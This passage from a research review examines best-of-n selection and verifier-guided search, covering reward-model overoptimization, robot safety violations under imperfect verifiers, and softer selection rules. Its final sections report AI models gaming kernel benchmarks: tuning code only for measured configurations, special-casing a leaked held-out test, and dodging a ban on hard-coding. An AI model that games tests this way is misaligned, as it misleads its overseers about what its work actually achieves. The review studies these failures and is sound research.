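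The ban also created a new weakness. Go has standoffs in which whoever plays first loses stones, so the right choice is to pass. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs because the restricted KataGo had to play in them. In one such position, the unrestricted program passed and won by 8.5 points, while the restricted one played and lost by 25.5.

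## Experiments that vary the number of candidates

Language models and robot controllers, unlike chess programs, can propose candidates that break a rule. Researchers can keep such a proposer fixed, increase n and judge the selected output by a measure not used to select it. Most experiments of this kind measure wrong or poor answers. One robot study from November 2026 also counts broken safety constraints.

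### A reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the judge, because they needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people. This *gold* model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller *proxy* models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. Best-of-n then picked the answer with the highest proxy score, and the gold model rated that answer.

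The average gold score rose with n and later fell, along the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which Gao and colleagues computed with the usual formula for best-of-n. The constant α sets the early gain, and β, which was smaller for larger proxy models, sets the later loss. They chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

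The curve peaks at d = α/2β, then falls slowly as n increases, because d grows only as the square root of log n. If the peak came at d = 2, or about 150 draws, best-of-n would still keep two thirds of its peak gain at 60,000 draws and would not lose all of it until about 24 million.

Answers to individual questions can get worse at a much smaller number of candidates than the average does. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy model's top choice from 10 answers was "A sponge". Its top choice from 100 was a description of a tornado, which had a far higher proxy score and a far lower gold score. From 30,000, it chose a definition of a pothole, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge. The gold model therefore makes mistakes too, and Gao and colleagues say the main thing their experiment leaves out is the gap between the gold model's labels and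 what people want.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 draws. They varied M, the number of labelled comparisons used to train the proxy, and found that the peak gain grew roughly as √(log M). Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%, so extra labels improve the best achievable result slowly.

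### Code that passes weak tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied a pass-or-fail verifier. Their system samples programs until one passes the unit tests or the budget runs out. They used the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, as the verifier, and the much larger test suite of HumanEval+ to check which passing programs were correct. A wrong program that passes the verifier is a *false positive*.

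Drawing more samples doesn't change the probability that a passing program is correct on any one task, so resampling can't raise accuracy above the share of passing programs that are correct. If a stronger model's first attempt is right more often than that, the weaker model can't match it with any number of samples. For several of the weaker models, this limit was below GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy.

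Across a set of tasks, false positives become more common as the budget grows, because the easy tasks get an accepted program early, which leaves the hard ones. In Stroebl and colleagues' example, Llama 3.1 8B succeeds on 87% of its attempts at easy tasks, which make up 58% of the set, and on 13% of its attempts at hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures imply the following results.

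| Draws allowed per task | Returns a correct program | Returns a wrong program | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 33% |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 18% |
| 5 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| No limit | 72% | 28% | 0% |

About 4% of passing programs are wrong on the easy tasks, compared with 63% on the hard ones. The best limit is two draws if a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, and one draw if it does twice as much harm.

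When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit in the actual samples was five draws or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models compared. The false positive rate rose much more slowly for some model families than for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

The models were also given instructions that the tests didn't check, such as a naming convention or a maximum line length. False positives broke these instructions more often than correct programs did. This is a harmless case of a restriction missing from the scorer. False positives make up a larger share of accepted programs as the budget grows, so broken instructions should also become more common, although the study didn't measure this directly.

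Results on mathematical reasoning are mixed. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked answers that a verifier had accepted and found more errors on problems that had needed more samples to produce an accepted answer. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, search guided by a trained verifier beat plain repeated sampling when there were few samples but did worse when there were many. But in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) got sustained gains from larger searches in which the model checked its own answers. This raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's reasoning performance above that of OpenAI's o1-Preview.

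### A robot with safety constraints

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied best-of-n selection for robots and measured violations of safety constraints directly. They used π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They ran it in simulation on 60 tasks from the LIBERO-Safety benchmark. The tasks restrict how the robot may grip objects and forbid contact with obstacles or simulated human hands.

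At each decision, the model proposed n short sequences of movements, with n set to 1, 5, 10, 30, 50 or 75. The verifier simulated the next five control steps of each sequence and scored it. Half of the score came from progress on the task and half from safety, with a penalty for each predicted violation. The robot followed the highest-scoring sequence for five steps, and then the process repeated.

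The researchers then put errors into the verifier's simulation while leaving the robot's world unchanged. One version added random noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm to each coordinate of the predicted object positions. A second made the simulated arm respond too weakly to commands, and a third made it respond too strongly. The researchers compared these versions with a verifier without errors, which the study calls perfect. *Safe completion* means finishing the task without breaking any constraint.

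| Selection | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate, no selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Best of 75, three imperfect verifiers pooled | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| – position noise | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| – arm too weak | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| – arm too strong | 47.8% | 9.5% |

More candidates still helped on average. The imperfect verifiers kept about half of the perfect verifier's gain in safe completion, but only a fifth of its reduction in violations. That reduction, 1.2 percentage points, could be due to chance.

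Some groups of tasks did much worse at large n than at moderate n.

| Tasks and verifier error | Change in n | Safe completion | Violations | Episodes at each n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human safety, hardest level; arm too strong | 30 to 75 | 82% to 70% | 10% to 18% | 50 |
| Obstacle avoidance, easiest level; arm too strong | 30 to 50 | 34% to 14% | 4% to 16% | 50 |
| Handing over a soda can; position noise | 5 to 75 | 50% to 10% | 0% to 0% | 10 |
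| Placing a banana; arm too weak | 5 to 50 | 60% to 20% | 40% to 80% | 10 |
| Placing a frying pan; position noise | 5 to 75 | 10% to 0% | 0% to 0% | 10 |

Khattar and colleagues chose these cases after seeing the results, so they show what can happen but not how often. The banana result, a rise from four violations in ten episodes to eight, is weak evidence by itself. If the true rate were 60% at both values of n, a rise at least that large would occur about one time in twenty, and there were 180 combinations of task and error to choose from. The human-safety result is stronger, because violations still rose from 13% to 20% with 18 repetitions per task. The obstacle-avoidance pattern weakened with more repetitions.

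The study treats a case as clear reward hacking when the verifier's predicted score for the selected actions rises while their true score does not. The frying pan meets this definition because the predicted score rose from 0.119 to 0.196 while the true score fell from 0.004 to −0.001, but the robot never broke a constraint there. In the two 50-episode groups, the predicted score fell between n = 30 and n = 75, so something other than reward hacking may have contributed to the extra violations. The easiest obstacle tasks under position noise come closest to showing both reward hacking and extra violations. From n = 30 to n = 75, the predicted score rose, the true score fell slightly, and the number of episodes with violations rose from seven to nine out of 50.

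### Violations the verifier predicts and violations it misses

The system can select an unsafe action in two ways. In an *accepted* violation, the verifier predicts the violation but the task score outweighs the penalty. Under the published formula, one predicted violation subtracts 0.1 from the score, while a new grasp on the right object adds 0.2. This can happen even with a perfect verifier, but a larger penalty would prevent it. In a *missed* violation, the verifier predicts no violation but the action breaks a constraint.

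To isolate the missed violations, Khattar and colleagues used *safety-first selection*, which discards every candidate with a predicted violation and picks the remaining candidate with the highest task score. They applied it to saved decisions from the position-noise runs at n = 75, on the 40 tasks at the two easier levels. At each decision, they used only the first 5 saved candidates, then the first 10, and so on up to all 75.

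The number of decisions with a missed violation rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75. That is about 1% of the decisions in this subset, estimated from the number of decisions recorded across all 60 tasks. The increase is far smaller than the fifteenfold maximum that the larger pool allows. But a robot makes dozens of decisions in an episode, and the number of episodes with at least two missed violations also rose with n.

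No selection rule that uses only the verifier's predictions can filter out these violations, because a missed violation has a predicted safety score of zero, the same as a safe action. Increasing the penalty has no effect because the penalty multiplies zero, and a stricter filter has no effect because zero is already a perfect score. A rule could make missed violations rarer by choosing less aggressively or by refusing to act, but identifying them takes information from outside the verifier, such as a second sensor.

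Part of the rise from 95 to 161 may come from which decisions the researchers counted. When the verifier predicted a violation for every candidate, safety-first selection chose nothing, so the researchers excluded the decision. This happened 268 times at n = 5, 68 times at n = 10, three times at n = 30 and never at n = 50 or n = 75. The counts for larger pools therefore include difficult decisions that the count at n = 5 omits. If a quarter of those 268 decisions ended in a missed violation at n = 75, they would account for the whole increase.

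The runs with a faulty simulated arm don't have this problem. The researchers did separate runs at each n and counted missed violations among the actions that the ordinary weighted score selected. The total number of decisions varied by less than 1%. Missed violations rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm was too weak and from 16 to 42 when it was too strong.

### Softer selection and refitted weights

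Khattar and colleagues tested two remedies at n = 75. The first, soft best-of-n, picks a candidate at random but favours those with high scores. They tried four degrees of softness, and the table gives the best one for each error.

| Verifier error | Safe completion, top score | Safe completion, softened | Violations, top score | Violations, softened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position noise | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
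| Arm too weak | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

The improvement is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because choosing the best of four settings on the same tasks used to measure them tends to overstate the gain. No single setting was best for every error, and the softest one lost most of the benefit of selection.

With either arm error, softened selection safely completed more tasks than always choosing the action that the perfect verifier scored highest (49.8%). That verifier is perfect only about the next five steps, and the action that looks best over that span may be a poor start to the whole task. Some of the benefit of softening may therefore come from relying less on a five-step score, independently of the errors that the researchers added.

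The second remedy was to refit the weights on safety and task progress to maximise the true score of the selected actions. This reversed the decline on the hardest human-safety tasks, where the arm was too strong. As n increased from 30 to 75, safe completion rose from 80% to 86% and violations fell from 6% to 4%.

The results across all the evaluated tasks were much less consistent. Compared with softened selection using the original weights, refitting cut violations from 5.4% to 4.4% when the arm was too strong but raised them from 3.2% to 5.1% when it was too weak. Under position noise, the fitting procedure, which was meant to correct the scorer, removed its safety restriction by setting the safety weight to zero. Safe completion rose from 45.5% to 47.7%, and violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%, even though the researchers had fitted the weights on the same tasks.

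### Cause and effect, and the source of the errors

The robot experiments can show whether n causes a difference because the researchers varied n and kept the proposer, the tasks and the robot's world the same. A reliable difference between n = 5 and n = 75 must therefore come from selecting among more candidates. The replay of saved decisions controls more, since it also fixes the situation and the candidates. But those decisions came from a robot that followed the weighted score, so the replay can't show where a robot that followed safety-first selection from the start would have ended up.

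The size of the effect depends on errors that the researchers invented. The position noise misplaces an object by about 16 cm on average, and a working camera system might be much more accurate or make more systematic errors. All the results come from one robot model in simulation.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) also used simulated robots, and studied errors that a verifier acquired through training. Its best-of-n system chose among noisy copies of an action from a policy that imitated demonstrations. With a verifier trained on 500 comparisons from a simulated judge, the best of 16 earned 530 points for opening a drawer, while a single noisy action earned 755. With 2,000 comparisons, selection beat the single action at every n. Ordinary accuracy checks may not reveal the problem. Another scorer, trained on 500 comparisons for the same task, ordered 88% of held-out pairs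 correctly, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true results of the plans it chose between. Bakshi and Bose measured task performance and did not count safety violations.

Coding agents provide some evidence in the other direction. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), one language model proposed four or eight actions at every turn of a task, and a second, more capable model chose among them. On 89 terminal tasks, the pass rate of the smaller proposer, Qwen3.6-35B, rose from 47.5% without selection to 55.2% with eight candidates. The researchers report checking that the gains did not come from cheating. On 36 hard tasks, a judge model also flagged fewer of Qwen's attempts for ignoring instructions, 20% with eight candidates compared with 36% without selection.

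These results may not carry over to the robot, because the selector had a different job from the robot's verifier. The selector read each proposed action and chose the one it judged most likely to make genuine progress, without a numerical score from the final tests. The pool was also small, with eight candidates, although the agent chose from a new pool at each of about 34 turns.

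## Experiments that soften or correct the selection rule

Khattar and colleagues' robot broke fewer safety constraints when it picked actions at random, with a bias towards high scores, than when it always took the top-scoring action. Researchers have tested similar selection rules on language models, but they measured correct answers or ratings from a second reward model and did not count violations. We can therefore only infer from the formula how likely such a rule is to pick a proposal that defeats a restriction.

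### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n gives each of the n answers a weight of e^(score/T), where T is the *temperature*, and draws one in proportion to the weights. As T approaches zero, the rule becomes ordinary best-of-n, and at a very high T the choice is almost uniformly random.

Suppose that three programs for the date-sorting task are in the pool.

| Candidate | Score | Chance at T = 0.1 | Chance at T = 1 |
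|---|---|---|---|
| Works, but imports a forbidden library | 1.0 | 88% | 44% |
| Works and follows the instruction | 0.8 | 12% | 36% |
| Follows the instruction but fails most tests | 0.2 | 0.03% | 20% |

Ordinary best-of-n would return the forbidden program every time. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 halves the chance of returning it, but the user then gets a broken program one time in five. The forbidden program remains the most likely choice at any temperature, because softening doesn't change the ranking of the candidates.

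### Choosing the temperature

The best temperature depends on how reliable the scorer is near the top of its range. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose a procedure called HedgeTune for finding it:

1. Collect a large set of answers and give each one two scores, one from the everyday scorer and one from a trusted judge.
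2. Replace each everyday score with its percentile, u, among all the answers.
3. Calculate how the judge's average score for the selected answer changes with the setting, which is n for best-of-n and T for soft selection.
4. Solve for the setting at which that average stops rising.

For best-of-n, the last step solves ∫ r(u)(1 + n ln u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0 for n over percentiles from 0 to 1, where r(u) is the judge's score at percentile u. For soft selection, it finds the temperature at which percentile and judge's score are uncorrelated among the answers the rule would return. As long as they are positively correlated, a lower temperature still helps.

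The judge's scores take the most compute. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language model or a large reward model as the judge, one that would be too slow to run on every request, since calibration happens only once. After that, soft selection takes no more compute than best-of-n.

They also state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the average true score either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. That seems too strong. Suppose answers between the 50th and 80th percentiles, and those above the 98th, are worth 1 and the rest 0. Best-of-n then averages 0.32 with one draw, 0.45 with three, 0.28 with twelve and 0.87 with a hundred, so the average changes direction twice. Someone tuning n should therefore plot the whole curve, because the first turning point may not give the best n.

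Khalaf and colleagues' first test used 60,000 answers to a single prompt, generated with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. They set the true score equal to the proxy score except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. With the top 5% of answers affected, soft selection at the best temperature yielded about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around 50 draws onward. The researchers designed the error that produced this gain, so the gain may not carry over to real reward models.

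A second test used reward models with 44 million parameters as proxies and a stronger reward model as the judge. It used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, a quarter of the proxies' training labels were wrong. Where best-of-n's true score rose and then fell, soft selection with a well-chosen temperature reached the peak without the later decline. In runs where the proxy always favoured worse answers, the best setting ignored the proxy and returned an ordinary sample.

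HedgeTune could fail to prevent a rare exploit in two ways. If the exploit appears in an average of one in 10,000 answers, a set of 12,600 answers to one prompt has a 28% chance of containing no example of it. The procedure also maximises an average, so it would accept a 1% chance of a serious violation in return for slightly better ordinary answers, unless the judge gave violations a very large negative score.

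Khalaf and colleagues also propose *best-of-Poisson*, which draws a random number of answers, μ + 1 on average, and returns the one with the highest proxy score. It has one setting instead of soft selection's two, and comes very close to the best possible trade-off between proxy score and KL divergence. Their formula implies that a rare top-scoring answer becomes about μ + 1 times as likely, so the method gives no more protection than best-of-n with the same average number of draws.

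### Coverage and pessimistic sampling

A reward model can be accurate on average and still fail at large n, like the earlier scorer that ordered 99.98% of pairs correctly but ranked every violation first. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* In some cases, best-of-n falls short of a good model by roughly √(n·ε²), which grows with n, where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary samples. The proof does not show that this happens with every reward model.

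How well any selection rule can do also depends on *coverage*, meaning how much probability the proposer gives to good answers. (Brown and colleagues used the word for the share of problems that at least one sample solves.) Huang and colleagues measure coverage by comparing the proposer with a hypothetical better model. For each answer, they divide the better model's probability by the proposer's, and C is the average of this ratio over the better model's answers. A low C means good coverage. For example, if the proposer is right 1% of the time and the better model gives only those correct answers, in the same proportions, C is 100. No selection rule can guarantee a shortfall below about a quarter of √(C·ε²), which is 0.025 for C = 100 and ε² = 0.0001.

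Best-of-n can come close to this limit with a well-chosen n if the ratio is similar for all good answers. If the ratio is far above average for some of them, an n large enough to find those answers also lets in more of the scorer's errors. The shortfall that best-of-n can guarantee then shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the limit shrinks in proportion to ε. With ε = 0.001, and ignoring constants, the guaranteed shortfall is 0.01 and the limit is 0.001.

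Their alternative, *InferenceTimePessimism*, uses one setting for the number of draws and another, β, for caution:

1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Find the cut-off λ for which max(0, score − λ)/β averages exactly 1 across the pool.
3. Use that quantity as each answer's weight, so that answers below the cut-off get zero.
4. Go through the answers in turn, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

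The weight is the factor by which the rule multiplies an answer's original probability. For scores between 0 and 1, the weight can't exceed 1 + 1/β, however large n is. Sometimes the procedure accepts nothing, mainly when n is small, and the version in the experiments then returns the top-scoring answer.

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on school, competition, and college-level mathematics and on college-level chemistry, with several small proposers and four reward models. The table shows how much each rule changed accuracy relative to a single answer when Mistral-7B solved school mathematics problems, with up to 8,192 draws for each rule.

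| Reward model | Best-of-n | Pessimistic sampling |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −12% | +4% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +22% | +25% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +58% | +57% |
| ArmoRM (8 billion) | +64% | +53% |

Pessimism helped most with the weakest reward model and reduced the gain from best-of-n with the strongest. On one problem that the researchers examined closely, ArmoRM scored every wrong answer below the best correct one. At large n, best-of-n will choose a correct answer to that problem, so pessimism can only make the result worse.

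The comparison favours pessimistic sampling, because the researchers chose the best β for it but left n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They report that best-of-n did about as well when n was well chosen, which their theory predicts for answers that are simply right or wrong. The practical advantage of pessimistic sampling is that a developer can increase n without watching for the point where accuracy starts to fall. But β still needs tuning. Sriraman and Block also prove that the method's shortfall in win rate can be arbitrarily many times larger than that of their own quantilizer-like rule.

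### A rare exploit in a pool of 10,000

Best-of-n's limit to what the base model sampled, which *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also notes, applies to the softer rules too, but they differ greatly in what they do with a rare exploit once they have drawn it. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 breaks a rule and scores 1. On an easy task all the honest answers score 0.8, and on a hard task they all score 0.2. With 10,000 draws, the formulas give these chances of returning the rule-breaking answer:

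| Selection rule | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Top score | 63% | 63% |
| Soft best-of-n, T = 0.1 | 0.07% | 19% |
| Soft best-of-n, T = 1 | 0.012% | 0.022% |
| Pessimistic sampling, β = 0.1 | 0.03% | 0.09% |

At a temperature of 0.1, soft selection works well on the easy task because thousands of honest answers score nearly as high as the exploit. On the hard task, honest answers get almost no weight, so soft selection returns the exploit about one time in five. The pessimistic rule does better because its weights rise linearly with the score, while soft selection's rise exponentially. Every rule in the table still returns the exploit more often than a single draw does (0.01%).

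These rules use only the scores, so the table would be the same if the rare answer were an excellent, legitimate solution with a score of 1 rather than an exploit. On the hard task, a user who chose pessimistic sampling to avoid the exploit would also miss such a solution more than 99.9% of the time.

Softening the selection rule reduced violations in the robot study, but those violations were common enough to measure in 600 episodes. The result is weak evidence about how softening would affect an exploit with a base rate of one in 10,000.

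### Penalising unfamiliar answers

A high score alone doesn't show whether an answer is good or exploits an error in the reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) adds a measure of how typical an answer is, on the theory that reward models make their worst errors on unusual answers.

The method takes each answer's internal representation from the first ten layers of a frozen reward model. A smaller network learns to predict this representation by training on up to 5,000 of the proposer's answers to training problems. It predicts well on similar answers but tends to predict badly on unusual ones. To select an answer, the system subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from each answer's reward score and returns the answer with the highest result.

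Yu and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and up to 512 draws. They trained the predictor only on school mathematics, not on the other two tasks in the table. Each cell gives accuracy at the best n, followed by accuracy at 512 draws.

| Task | Reward score alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| Competition mathematics | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
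| Hard reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On school mathematics, the combined rule beat best-of-n by 9.6 percentage points at 512 draws. The 15.5% improvement that the paper highlights is relative, and compares the combined rule at its best n with best-of-n at 512 draws. The gain over best-of-n with a well-chosen n was 3.3 points. On the two harder tasks, ignoring the reward model and returning the most typical answer worked best, which reflects the reward model's poor performance there more than the strength of the penalty.

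Training the predictor requires no correctness labels, but choosing the size of the penalty does. Each answer needs two more network passes, which take about as much computation as the original scoring and can run in parallel. Yu and colleagues note that an earlier regularised best-of-n method by Jinnai and colleagues needs computation that grows with the square of n. For 512 answers, that means about 131,000 pairs. In a direct comparison on school mathematics, the penalty kept its accuracy better at large n than soft selection, best-of-Poisson or Huang and colleagues' rule, and combining it with any of them made little difference.

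The method's accuracy depends heavily on the predictor's target. When the predictor learned to match a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's own layers, accuracy at 512 draws never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the best setting of the actual method. A more elaborate predictor matched the reward model's layers more closely but did slightly worse than a simple one. Yu and colleagues think it had also become too good at predicting unusual answers, which makes prediction error a weaker warning of them.

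Some of the improvement came from penalizing answers that ignored a formatting instruction. The prompt told the model to end with its numerical answer in a fixed format, but the reward model tended not to penalize answers that didn't. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong and badly formatted answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. This is the closest these language-model experiments come to testing a restriction missing from the scorer. But ignoring the format was unusual in the predictor's training data, and not all violations are unusual.

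In the date-sorting task, for instance, importing a well-known library is so common in ordinary programs that a predictor trained on them would have seen it many times, and the penalty would do nothing. The exploit's frequency also matters. If it appears in 1% of answers, 5,000 training examples will contain about fifty cases, which may be enough for the predictor to learn it as normal. If it appears in one answer in 10,000, there is a 61% chance that the training set contains none. The penalty is therefore most likely to catch exploits that are both rare and unlike ordinary answers. Yu and colleagues expect their results to carry over to safety tasks, but they did not test any.

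An original solution can be as unfamiliar as an exploit, and if both have the same reward score and prediction error, they get the same score under the rule. Yu and colleagues prove that their penalty beats best-of-n in a simplified model, but the proof assumes that only familiar features affect an answer's true quality. That may be reasonable for school mathematics, where correct solutions usually resemble one another, but it is a poor assumption for a search meant to find new ideas. If AlphaGo's developers had trained such a predictor on human games and subtracted its error from the value of each move, the penalty would probably have counted against move 37.

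## Program search: controlled studies and reports from use

In program search, the scores change what the model proposes, because each new prompt contains surviving programs and their test results. The n·p ceiling on best-of-n therefore doesn't apply. Soft best-of-n, pessimistic sampling and the penalty on unfamiliar answers can't change the model's proposals, because they all choose from a finished pool.

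### How small edits add up to an exploit

Suppose an exploit takes three edits, and each rewrite has a 1% chance of making the next one. If the edits are independent, about one sample in a million contains all three, so best-of-1,000 could return the exploit at most 0.1% of the time. A loop that keeps each edit needs about 300 rewrites on average and finishes within 1,000 rewrites 99.7% of the time.

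Program search can build an exploit edit by edit only if each edit raises the score by itself. If the first two edits make no difference, a loop that keeps only improvements discards them, and the model has to propose the whole exploit at once, as in best-of-n. Program search is therefore most prone to exploits that raise the score a little with each edit.

A program that exploits a flaw in the checking code can affect later programs through its output as well as its code. In AlphaEvolve's usual mode, Georgiev and colleagues scored each new program on how much it improved the best construction found so far. A construction that scored well because of such a flaw would have become the starting point for later programs.

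### Three models and 22 GPU tasks

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) studied the simplest version of the loop, with one surviving program and one proposed replacement per round. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote *kernels*, programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU), for ten tasks from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography. Most runs lasted 10 to 15 rounds. No prompt asked the models to cheat.

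Each kernel ran on a few configurations, usually three, that differed in settings such as problem size. Its score was the geometric mean of its speeds, each as a fraction of the hardware's limit, and a wrong output on any configuration reduced the score to zero. When the search ended, Gallego ran the surviving kernel once on a configuration that the search had never used.

A win was a kernel at least 1.05 times as fast as the starting kernel on the measured configurations. Of 53 wins, 16 (30%) failed to transfer, meaning that on the held-out configuration they gave wrong output or fell short of the 1.05 threshold. With so few wins, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 44%. An audit then looked for the cause of each failure.

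| Kind | What the kernel does | Failed wins | Example: measured speedup, held-out speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Selective tuning | Runs fast on the measured configurations and stays correct but slow on others | 9 | 8.14×, 0.90× |
| B. Wrong elsewhere | Gives wrong output in code that the search never ran | 2 | 36.5×, wrong output |
| C. Leaked test | Contains special code for a held-out configuration that the task description named | 0, but four wins passed this way | 3.92×, 4.08× |
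| D. Overfit | Uses a method that suits the measured data or sizes, without identifying a configuration | 3 | 6.87×, 1.02× |
| Benign | Is a real improvement, but the hardware limit leaves no room for a gain on the held-out configuration | 2 | 1.40×, 1.01× |

If kinds A to C count as gaming, 11 of the 16 failures were gamed. Four wins that passed were also gamed, bringing the total to 15 of 53. The audit covered every failure but only a few of the passes, so the true number may be higher.

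### One kernel, round by round

One task was a round of the sumcheck protocol, which is used in some cryptographic proofs and multiplies d tables of numbers together. Every measured configuration had d = 2, while the held-out one had d = 3 and a different prime field, the number system used for the arithmetic.

In round 4, Claude Opus 4.7 added a branch on d. When d was 2, the kernel ran hand-optimised code that needed three multiplications per pair of entries. For any other value it ran a general method, and speeding up that method would not have improved the measured results. In the model's explanation, d = 2 was "the benchmark case". The final kernel was 8.14 times as fast as the original on the measured configurations and 10% slower than the original on the held-out one.

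The task description had prohibited hard-coding configuration values as constants. The kernel technically met this rule because it read d from memory at run time and then compared it with 2. Gallego concludes that banning one way of writing code favours programs that do the same thing in another way.

Banning the branch would probably not have solved the problem either. When Gallego repeated the run, the new winner had no branch on d, but Opus had optimised multiplication only in the measured prime field. The speedup was 5.3 on the measured configurations and 0.89, a slowdown, on the held-out one.

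Some of the other cases may not count as gaming. On another task, Opus rewrote a shared subroutine so that the kernel ran 2.10 times as fast when each thread used the subroutine three times. The held-out configuration used it fifteen times per thread, which overloaded the processor's fastest storage and cut the speed to 0.34 times the original. The code does not check which configuration is running, and the held-out one never appears in the model's reasoning. Gallego classed this as selective tuning, while a second grader, working blind, called it overfitting.

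Both graders were language models, and they agreed on 15 of the 21 cases they reviewed. Gallego required each grade to cite specific code or measurements, which lets other people check it.

The wrong outputs look even more like ordinary mistakes. In a task on table lookups, Gemini wrote code for a second prime field with a constant that was wrong by about five parts in nine billion. GPT-5.5 wrote similar code with the right constant, and its kernel ran 27.2 times as fast as the original on the held-out configuration. Both kernels scored very well during the search, which never ran the code in which they differed.

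*Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026), which introduced the ten science tasks, describes the other such failure. Opus wrote separate versions of a sampling program for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and sent any other dimension to the 32-dimensional version, which gave wrong samples on the held-out 24-dimensional case. Gemini's and GPT-5.5's kernels for the same task worked on that case and ran more than 17 times as fast as the original.

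### Removing the leaked configuration

Three of the cryptography task descriptions named the held-out configuration by mistake. Gallego tested the effect by rerunning those tasks with each model, once with the original description and once with the mention of that configuration removed.

With the leak, four of the nine winning kernels contained special code for the held-out configuration. Without the leak, all four cases disappeared. GPT-5.5 wrote one other kernel that included the held-out configuration, although the model had not been told about it. That configuration was a standard size in public specifications, and the model had tuned the code for every size it listed, so the kernel transferred well.

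The leak's effect on test results is much less clear. Seven of the nine kernels passed with the leak and eight passed without it. Gallego stresses one task on which GPT-5.5's held-out speedup fell from 2.31 with the leak to 0.68 without it. But on that task, Opus and Gemini both failed with the leak and passed without it. Each result comes from a single run. The experiment is good evidence that models write code for a test they have been told about, but weak evidence on how often this turns a failure into a pass.

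### A limit that depends on feedback

Gallego also derives a limit on how misleading a score can become. It depends on how much the search learns about its tests, measured in bits, instead of on the number of candidates. Suppose that the tests are N configurations drawn at random, that scores span a range B, and that the search receives k bits of feedback. With probability at least 1 − β, no candidate's measured score exceeds its true average by more than

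B · √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N)

If the model is sent only whether each candidate beat the old program, it receives one bit of feedback per round. For ten rounds, three configurations and 95% confidence, the formula then gives an error limit of 1.33B, which guarantees nothing because it is more than the whole range of scores. Limiting the error to a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations, or about 67,000 if the model received the detailed timings that Gallego's loop sent back.

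The limit holds whatever the model's objective is. But it only relates the measured score to the average over the distribution the tests were drawn from, so it doesn't apply to a new kind of configuration.

### Visible gains without real gains

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 study from the company Weco AI, tested longer searches on two benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each ran three times per task, with 100 steps of tree search over programs in each run. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, reprints the study in full.

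On 43 tasks from KernelBench, a benchmark of GPU kernels, the visible score was the kernel's speed in isolation, and the real score was the speed of training a whole neural network that used the kernel. On ten optimisation problems from ALE-Bench, which come from programming contests, the visible score used a few test cases and the real score used the full hidden set. The study counts a result as reward hacking if the visible score improved but the real one didn't, which happened in 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench.

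This definition covers much more than cheating. If a kernel takes up 2% of training time, doubling its speed shortens training by only 1%, and timing noise could hide the gain. A real improvement could therefore count as a hack. The ALE-Bench figure measures overfitting to a small set of tests, which can happen without any attempt to evade them.

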